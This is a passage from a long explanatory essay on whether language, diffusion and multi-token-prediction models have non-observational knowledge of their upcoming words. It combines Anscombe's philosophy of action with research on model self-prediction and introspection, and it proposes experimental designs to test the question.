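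Xia and colleagues left LLaDA and Dream unchanged and added a small memory that persists from pass to pass. A gate controls how much of the memory each pass overwrites. Scores on mathematics and code rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues' method for carrying states between passes raised LLaDA's score on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle from 23.4% to 38.3% with 128-token answers. But when they trained only the added parts, the score was 23.1%, so the gain in that test depended on retraining the rest of the network too.

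Passing on numbers instead of words doesn't by itself make a model's self-knowledge less observational. If Moria kept her diary in a private code, she would still be looking up her plans. She is a spectator because she infers from the entry what she is going to do, and nothing in Relay's design requires such an inference. Relay feeds the carried states straight into the computation that predicts the next tokens, which is more like continuing a train of thought than consulting notes.

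But the same is true of the tokens. In Relay's formula, the network adds the carried states to the token embeddings and processes the sum. If the carried states can be part of a continuing process, it is hard to see why the tokens on the canvas must instead be evidence that the network observes. The third step of the argument needs more support than the fact that the draft is made of words.

In continuous diffusion, the canvas contains vectors until the end, so there are no words to reread. As in LLaDA, the states inside the network's layers can disappear after each step, and the next step starts from a record of earlier work. But this record can hold a partly made choice, such as a vector between "mat" and "sofa", whereas Moria's diary contains only plans she has already formed. Some systems combine the two approaches. Rozonover and colleagues describe one called CADD, which gives each position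 a continuous variable as well as a token.

Carried states also make the third condition easier to test, because a researcher could change them without changing the canvas. Basic masked diffusion has no such test because it carries no hidden state from one pass to the next. Rozonover and colleagues suggest probing and steering Relay's states as future work.

### Before anything is written down

Within a single pass, the states at different positions can influence each other before the system has chosen a word for any of them. In the sentence about Ana, the states at the two masked positions for the city's name can influence each other, but the system still samples each word separately.

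He, Welleck and Fried (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* by training diffusion models in which masked positions could draw on the visible words but not on each other. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra logic puzzles. They call positions "latent tokens" when the network predicts them, but doesn't yet write them, while working out another word. They also built a model with an adjustable number of latent tokens, and its answers improved as the number increased.

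Some of this benefit may come from more computation, since the restricted models processed only about half as many tokens. As He and colleagues point out, masked positions also give the network extra capacity and an extra training signal, and ordinary diffusion training doesn't separate these effects. Still, training pushes each of these positions to represent a particular missing word, so they are more than spare capacity.

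He and colleagues then used multi-token prediction to add latent tokens to left-to-right models, which greatly improved the models' results on the same kinds of puzzle. The extra positions in these models help to predict the next token, whereas nothing in the network uses the output of the extra heads in Meta's design.

Autoregressive models can also settle part of a reply before they write it. G. and Lindsey gave models open-ended prompts that let them choose the topic. Post-trained models had largely settled on a topic before the first token, and their predictions became less certain when the researchers started the reply on a different one.

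In these cases, the model can't be learning its plan by reading its own output, because it hasn't produced any. That satisfies the third condition as this reference defines it. But the network could still be making a forecast from the prompt, which would not be non-observational knowledge in Anscombe's sense.

### Writing with closed eyes

People read their own words as they write, but nobody concludes that they find out what they are writing by looking. Anscombe points out that a person can write with their eyes shut. Sight helps them write neatly and stay on the paper, but "the essential thing he does, namely to write such-and-such" doesn't depend on sight.

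For a language model, the nearest equivalent to writing with closed eyes would be predicting later words without receiving the ones the system has just chosen. Separate prediction heads do this, and they can produce "New Angeles". A person writing "Los Angeles" with closed eyes may run the letters together but is very unlikely to write "New Angeles". A language model therefore depends on the transcript more than a writer depends on sight, because the transcript supplies the word that was chosen.

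Li thinks Anscombe underrates the role of perception even in human action. A writer with closed eyes still feels the pen against the paper, and someone with no sensation at all probably could not write. Li distinguishes three roles perception might play. It could enable an action, as light enables reading. It could provide evidence from which people infer what they are doing. Or it could be part of their practical knowledge. Like Anscombe, Li rejects the evidential role, but he argues that perception does more than enable action.

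Li develops a proposal from Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation*, published in 2024. Haddock imagines a woman opening a window when someone covers her eyes. She may carry on by touch and still know that she is opening it, but she no longer knows how far she has got. When she can see, she knows both. Haddock argues that she then has a single piece of knowledge with two sides, rather than one piece about herself combined with another about the window. In this knowledge, he argues, she knows herself as the one acting and the window as the thing she is acting on.

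He contrasts this with someone who observes that a certain person is ringing a bell, realises that he is that person, and concludes that he is ringing it. That conclusion depends on identifying himself, a step the woman at the window doesn't need.

Li objects that Haddock says what this unity is not without explaining what it is, and doesn't make clear how an agent's perception differs from an onlooker's. Li's answer draws on Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that people often perceive things in terms of what they have to do. They see a tram as something to catch, or a window as something to open. Someone writing sees the marks already on the page as a guide to the next strokes and the margins as barriers, so vision directs the writing as well as checking it.

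A language model that reviews a finished conversation might infer that it recommended the train because the assistant recommended it and the model is the assistant. Generating text doesn't require this inference. When "Angeles" is on the canvas, it directly affects the model's prediction of the word before it. DiffusionGemma also treats its own draft differently from the user's words, because it can replace tokens on the canvas but not in the prompt.

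The comparison with Li's writer has a limit. On Li's account, the window appears to the woman as hers to open, which depends on her being conscious of herself. The way tokens constrain one another doesn't show that a language model has any similar self-consciousness.

### Reading in order to steer

On Schwenkler's less demanding view, knowledge is practical if the agent uses it to steer the action. *Perception and Practical Knowledge* (Schwenkler, 2011) illustrates this with an example from Brian O'Shaughnessy. A conductor has to hear the orchestra in order to conduct it, but listens in order to direct what comes next, while the audience hears the same sounds without directing what follows.

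One of Anscombe's examples fits this view well. A physiologist wants someone to lower her arm at exactly the speed at which it would fall. He gives her a handle connected to a moving device and tells her to keep the device level. With practice she can do this without paying attention to how her arm moves. Schwenkler says that if the task is hard enough, she knows by sight that the device is level. He still counts this as practical knowledge, because she would move differently if she saw the device tilt. By contrast, a pedestrian who notices that crossing the road operates the traffic lights would have crossed the same way without noticing.

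Schwenkler's test also allows for people who can't check their work. In an example from Donald Davidson, a clerk makes a stack of carbon copies while doubting that he is pressing hard enough to mark the bottom ones. Schwenkler holds that the clerk is still making the copies intentionally if he would press harder if he learned that they weren't coming out.

By this standard, rereading doesn't count against a model that uses what it reads to keep its writing on course. Of the two diffusion models, DiffusionGemma is better able to do this, because it can change a wrong answer after the working appears, while LLaDA can only adjust the words around it. An autoregressive model that meant to write "mat" and reads "sofa" could add "or rather, the mat". If it continues with a story about the sofa instead, either it is responding more like a reader or it never planned where the cat sat.

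But a thermostat also senses the temperature and corrects it. Schwenkler's account explains how perception can serve an intention a person already has, so corrections alone can't show that a model has an intention.

Castellà denies that practical knowledge rests even partly on perception. If he is right, a model that has to read a token to learn which word the sampler chose knows that word only by observation, and this applies to autoregressive models as much as to diffusion models. His view leaves open how a model might know the words still to come, which it can't yet read.

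The table compares the four main designs. The row for masked diffusion describes LLaDA without added memory, and the row for MTP heads applies when checking is lossless.

| System | Where is upcoming output represented? | What reads it? | Can it be revised? | Can the output depart from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | In the next-token probabilities and, implicitly, in the internal states | The sampler reads the probabilities, and later positions draw on the stored states | Later states can favour a different continuation, but emitted tokens stay | Yes, through sampling or a change of direction |
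| MTP heads | In the heads' probabilities and the drafted tokens | The main model reads the drafted tokens in order to check them | The system discards rejected tokens and drafts again | Yes, the main model's probabilities decide |
| Masked diffusion | In the states and predictions at masked positions | Other masked positions draw on the states during the same pass, and the sampling program reads the predictions | The network makes new predictions on every pass, but committed tokens stay | Yes, until the system commits a token |
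| Continuous diffusion | In the vectors at every position | The network reads them at the next step | Yes, until the final conversion into words | Early vectors can lead to other words, and the final conversion can introduce errors |

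## Can models report their upcoming words, and would explicit prediction help?

A model meets the fourth condition if it can use its representation of upcoming words when it answers questions and reasons. A state can guide what a model does without being available in this way. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) give a clear example in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters to shop for 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, was choosing a washing machine, and the researchers gave him a hidden numerical weight for each of five features, such as noise and price. The model saw pairs of machines and learned which one he would pick, but never saw the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to state them.

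Partway through training, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden ones, so it had largely learned the preferences. But the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it was using. After more training on choices alone, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The preferences therefore guided the model's choices before it could report them accurately.

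The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training layer by layer, the version that could report its preferences responded five or six layers earlier than the version that couldn't. A smaller model reported its preferences badly after normal training, but much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that a network can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to use.

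Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found a similar gap. They altered a model's internal states for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of its base training, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The alterations were artificial and very large, but the early result shows that a model can fail to report information that a probe easily finds in its states.

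### What an MTP head can't tell the model

Suppose a user asks a model with MTP heads what the fourth word of its next reply will be. The main head writes the answer and can't use the other heads' predictions, because nothing in the main model reads them. Those predictions would also be about the wrong text. While the model is writing "The fourth word will be", the other heads are predicting the rest of that sentence, not the reply the user asked about.

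The trunk might still contain the information, since joint training pushes its final state towards representing several future tokens. But only the heads read that final state, so if information about a later word forms only there, it probably comes too late for the model to report it. The information may form earlier in some cases. In Huang and colleagues' star-graph experiments, training the network to predict several future tokens changed what it attended to in the third and fourth of its eight layers. This kind of training could therefore make later words easier to report, but the improvement would come from the trunk, so it would remain if developers removed the heads.

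DiffusionGemma has a better chance of reporting its predictions, because they return to the network as input on the next pass, where every layer can use them. Reporting them is therefore possible in principle, but experiments would have to test whether the model can do it.

### Asking models to predict themselves

The usual test of self-prediction comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the response it would give. For example, if the model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer to a question about the second character is "u". They asked for a property because a model asked for the whole response could just respond to the prompt instead. The models had to answer without reasoning aloud.

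Before any special training, the models Binder and colleagues tested predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same examples, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. The researchers argue that if an outsider with the same evidence does worse in this cross-model test, the model must be using information about itself that the outsider lacks.

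They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from a Claude model. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although no one had trained it on questions about the change.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its own response by self-simulation, working out internally what it would write and then deriving the property from that. This would explain why the models failed when the answer depended on a long response, such as the name of the main character in a story. Even after training, GPT-4o did not beat the baseline at predicting the third word of its output. To predict that word correctly in a single pass, a network has to account for two earlier words that it hasn't written. Multi-token prediction trains a network on much the same problem, so one would expect it to help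 here.

### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, March 2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, a set of four self-prediction tasks for models without special training. In one task, the model reads a creative-writing question and predicts the K-th word (for example, the second) it would write if it answered normally. It must give only that word, without reasoning aloud first. In a separate run, the model answers the question, always taking the most probable token. The prediction is correct only if it matches the K-th word of that answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

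Across ten models and 200 questions, scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. These scores are hard to interpret because the main text gives K as 1 to 10 and the appendix as 1 to 3. If K is 1, the model only has to report the word it would otherwise have written next, which every autoregressive model already represents. Predicting the tenth word is much harder. The published table gives one score per model, so we can't tell how much of each score comes from predicting the first word. The table also has no baseline for guessing common words, which matters because replies to creative-writing prompts often start in similar ways.

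Naphade and colleagues checked that different models' complete answers varied, which they take as evidence that a model can't succeed by giving a standard answer. But even very different stories can start with the same word, such as "The". Exact matching can also be too strict, since a model that predicts "big" and writes "large" gets no credit, although it may have known roughly what it would say.

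On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. The result combines all four tasks, which include recognizing which prompt led to a response and guessing a secret word from clues, so it isn't specific to predicting upcoming words. Unlike Binder and colleagues, Naphade and colleagues did not train the outside models on the target's behaviour, so those models may have done worse only because they lacked that training.

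Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation for some correct reports. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond to prompts with randomly assigned first or second words. When asked what its first or second word would be, the model tended to give the assigned word, although its training had included no such questions. It may have learned to produce that word whenever it saw the prompt, even inside another question. Its correct answer could therefore be a repetition of the trained response rather than a report of it.

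The task also involves predicting a reply that the model isn't currently writing. The model gives a one-word prediction and stops, and the full reply comes from a different run. A correct prediction shows that the model can work out what it would say, but not that it can access a plan it is already carrying out, as a speaker can when interrupted.

### Similar models and cheap methods

In the cross-model test, a model may predict itself best even if it has no special access to its own states, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this similarity in 21 open models, without any special training. They measured which of two words each model gave the higher probability after a given text, then asked the model which was the better continuation. Some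 of the models were versions of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights. If models have special access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of such a near-twin.

A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. Once Song and colleagues accounted for that similarity, they found no advantage for a model judging itself, on word prediction or on a similar test of grammar. This is strong evidence that models can't access their own next-word probabilities without training, though the researchers accept that larger commercial models or other tasks might give a different result.

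*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a middle position. It argues that models predict themselves better than others do because they have access to the concepts they have learned, but that this doesn't require any awareness of their own processing. More recent evidence is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and found that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. Lack of ability therefore can't explain that result, but the more capable models were not necessarily similar to the ones they were explaining.

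Researchers also disagree about what should count as privileged access. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" standard, under which an accurate report counts if the internal state it describes helped cause it. Its example is a model that correctly infers its own temperature (a setting that controls how random its word choices are) from the text it has written.

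Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a patient who reads a thermometer to check for a fever isn't introspecting. When the researchers asked models to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always judged their sampling temperature to be high, whatever it really was. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's. The researchers propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less.

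Under this standard, a correct report of a model's next token wouldn't count as introspection, because an outsider can always find that token by running a copy of the model for one pass. Finding the tenth token this way takes ten passes in sequence. A model that could reliably name it after one pass would have an advantage over an outsider limited to the same amount of computation, unless the outsider had a similar shortcut.

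### Can the input explain the report?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares the model with an outside predictor that needs even less compute. It re-examines experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' internal states. In one experiment, the label describes how a model handles a conflict between what it has learned and what the prompt tells it, for example when the prompt says that the capital of France is Rome. Gemma 3 27B predicted one such label correctly 48% of the time. A simple probe that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them, was correct 57% of the time. Although the labels came from internal states, predicting them this well did not require access to those states.

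Singh and colleagues' result suggests that the word task needs a probe as a control, because a probe might learn that requests for stories usually lead to replies starting with "Once". They did not test Introspect-Bench, so their result doesn't show that a probe could match models' scores on it.

They also argue that introspection in a strong sense requires second-order computation as well as privileged access, so the model must represent facts about its own representations and not merely use them. They accept that self-simulation could give a model privileged access but deny that it meets this further requirement. The requirement also affects concept-injection experiments, where researchers insert a state and ask whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it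 is.

However, second-order computation may be the wrong thing to require for knowledge of one's own upcoming words. A woman asked what she is about to say normally decides what to say, if she hasn't already, and her answer expresses that decision rather than describing a plan she has inspected. Anscombe would regard a speaker who had to monitor her own plans as a kind of spectator. Singh and colleagues mention a related view, on which people answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. Self-simulation is more like this than like looking inward. But the woman's answer normally commits her to saying those words, whereas simulating a reply doesn't commit the model to writing the same one later.

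### Comparing models with and without explicit prediction

As of December 2026, no published study appears to test self-reports in a diffusion model, or to compare them in models trained with and without multi-token prediction. In *Introspective Diffusion Language Models*, Yu, Jian and colleagues (2026) use "introspective" in a different sense from self-report, for a model that accepts the tokens it generated earlier when it checks them again. They found that autoregressive models do this more consistently than diffusion models, and designed a diffusion model that does it better. A model could pass this check without being able to report its upcoming words.

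An experiment to decide whether explicit prediction helps could have five parts.

1. Researchers train a next-token model, a multi-token model and a diffusion model on the same data, with the same size and amount of computation. They train each one twice, from different random starting weights, so that every model has a near-twin.
2. They train each model, and its twin, on examples of how the first of the two answers questions. The twin is the outside predictor, with the same evidence and very similar abilities.
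3. They ask for each of the next ten words separately, and also for the gist, such as whether the model will recommend the train. They compare the answers with those of the twin, a probe on the input and a guess at the most common word.
4. They stop a reply partway and copy the run, including its stored states. One copy finishes the reply, while the other answers a question about it. Neither can see what the other writes.
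5. In some runs, they alter the state that represents a later word before making the copies, leaving the text unchanged. They then check whether the reply and the report both change.

The important measure is the gap between each model and its twin, because multi-token training might improve both. Suppose the next-token model correctly predicts its own fourth word 50% of the time and its twin predicts that word 45% of the time, while the multi-token model gets 60% and its twin 58%. The multi-token model is ten points more accurate, but its advantage over its twin is only two points, compared with five for the next-token model. If explicit prediction gives a model special access to its upcoming words, the multi-token model should have the larger advantage, particularly at the distances covered by its training.

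DiffusionGemma can write by diffusion or one token at a time with the same weights, so it allows an easier but partial test. A difference between its reports in the two modes couldn't come from different training data, but it could come from the model's unequal training for them.

### Changing the draft

Accurate reports alone wouldn't show that the model is using the state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report internal quantities such as the activity of a single artificial neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's activity directly, the reports often didn't reflect the change, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the activity from other information that usually accompanied it, which the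 researchers call "causal bypass". They greatly reduced it by also training the models to report altered values.

For upcoming words, the researchers could take a rhyming poem in which the model is heading for "rabbit" and change the state so that it heads for "habit". There are four possible results:

| Does the reply change? | Does the report change? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The same state guides the reply and is available for report |
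| Yes | No | The state steers the reply, but the model can't report it |
| No | Yes | The model can report the state, but the state doesn't guide the reply |
| No | No | The state matters to neither, or the change was too small |

Changing an MTP head's output should affect neither the model's report of its upcoming words nor the words themselves, provided that the system checks drafts losslessly. The test therefore has to change the trunk state that the head reads, or an earlier state that carries the same information.

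Even if both change, the altered state might make the model more likely to write "habit" anywhere, including in its report. To rule this out, researchers could ask for a property, as Binder and colleagues did, such as the first letter of the last word, which should change from "r" to "h". They could also ask the altered model an unrelated question and check that "habit" doesn't appear in the answer.

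*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses two controls that would help here. The first compares a model's reports with those of a copy given only the visible text. In the poem, the copy would have the same weights as the altered model but no altered state. If the copy reported "habit" just as often, the altered model's report could have come from the text. The second control is a sham intervention, which would change an irrelevant state to test whether an unrelated disturbance also affects the answers.

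Sampling adds another complication, because a model can't be expected to predict a random draw that hasn't happened yet. Researchers could let the first copy finish the reply many times and compare the report with the range of results. In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it can predict this distribution, it should give "a" a probability of 70% as the second letter.

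### When the report and the reply share a canvas

In an autoregressive model, a report written before the reply can influence the reply because it becomes part of the model's input. The model might predict "Angeles" and then write "Angeles" because the prediction is in the transcript. But it can't later revise the prediction to match the reply.

In a diffusion model, a report about an upcoming word and the answer containing that word can influence each other. Suppose a user asks where Ana went and also asks the model to say beforehand what the fifth word of its answer will be. The report and the answer, "She flew to Los Angeles yesterday", are on one canvas. If LLaDA commits "Angeles" in the answer before it fills in the report, the report may just copy it. If it commits the report first, it may write the answer to match. DiffusionGemma can keep adjusting both until they agree. The report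 could match the answer every time, even if the model had no information about the fifth word before it started writing.

A log of each pass would show which token became permanent first, but the network may have computed either one earlier. A better check would be for researchers to fix the report as "York" and see whether Ana now goes to New York, then fix the city in another run and see whether the report changes to match. This would show how strongly each affects the other, but not what the model could have reported without reading the other text.

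To find that out, researchers could stop the process after a few passes and make two copies of the canvas. One copy would finish the answer normally. The other would get an extra slot for the report, which the researchers would read after a single pass, before the model could complete the answer and copy from it. They would compare this report only with the answer from the untouched copy. The question should concern a position that is still masked or uncertain, and the outside predictor should see the same unfinished canvas. Because the model hasn't practised answering questions in this format, it would need some training on it, and the twin would need the same training.

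In another test, researchers could shift DiffusionGemma's blend of possible words for Ana's destination from "Los Angeles" to "New York" just before copying the run, without changing any visible token. If the finished answer and the separate report both changed to New York, while an unaltered copy reading the same canvas still predicted Los Angeles, the report would have used information that the canvas didn't show. LLaDA carries no such blend between passes, so researchers would have to alter its states during the pass in which it gives the report, and make the same change in the copy that finishes the answer.
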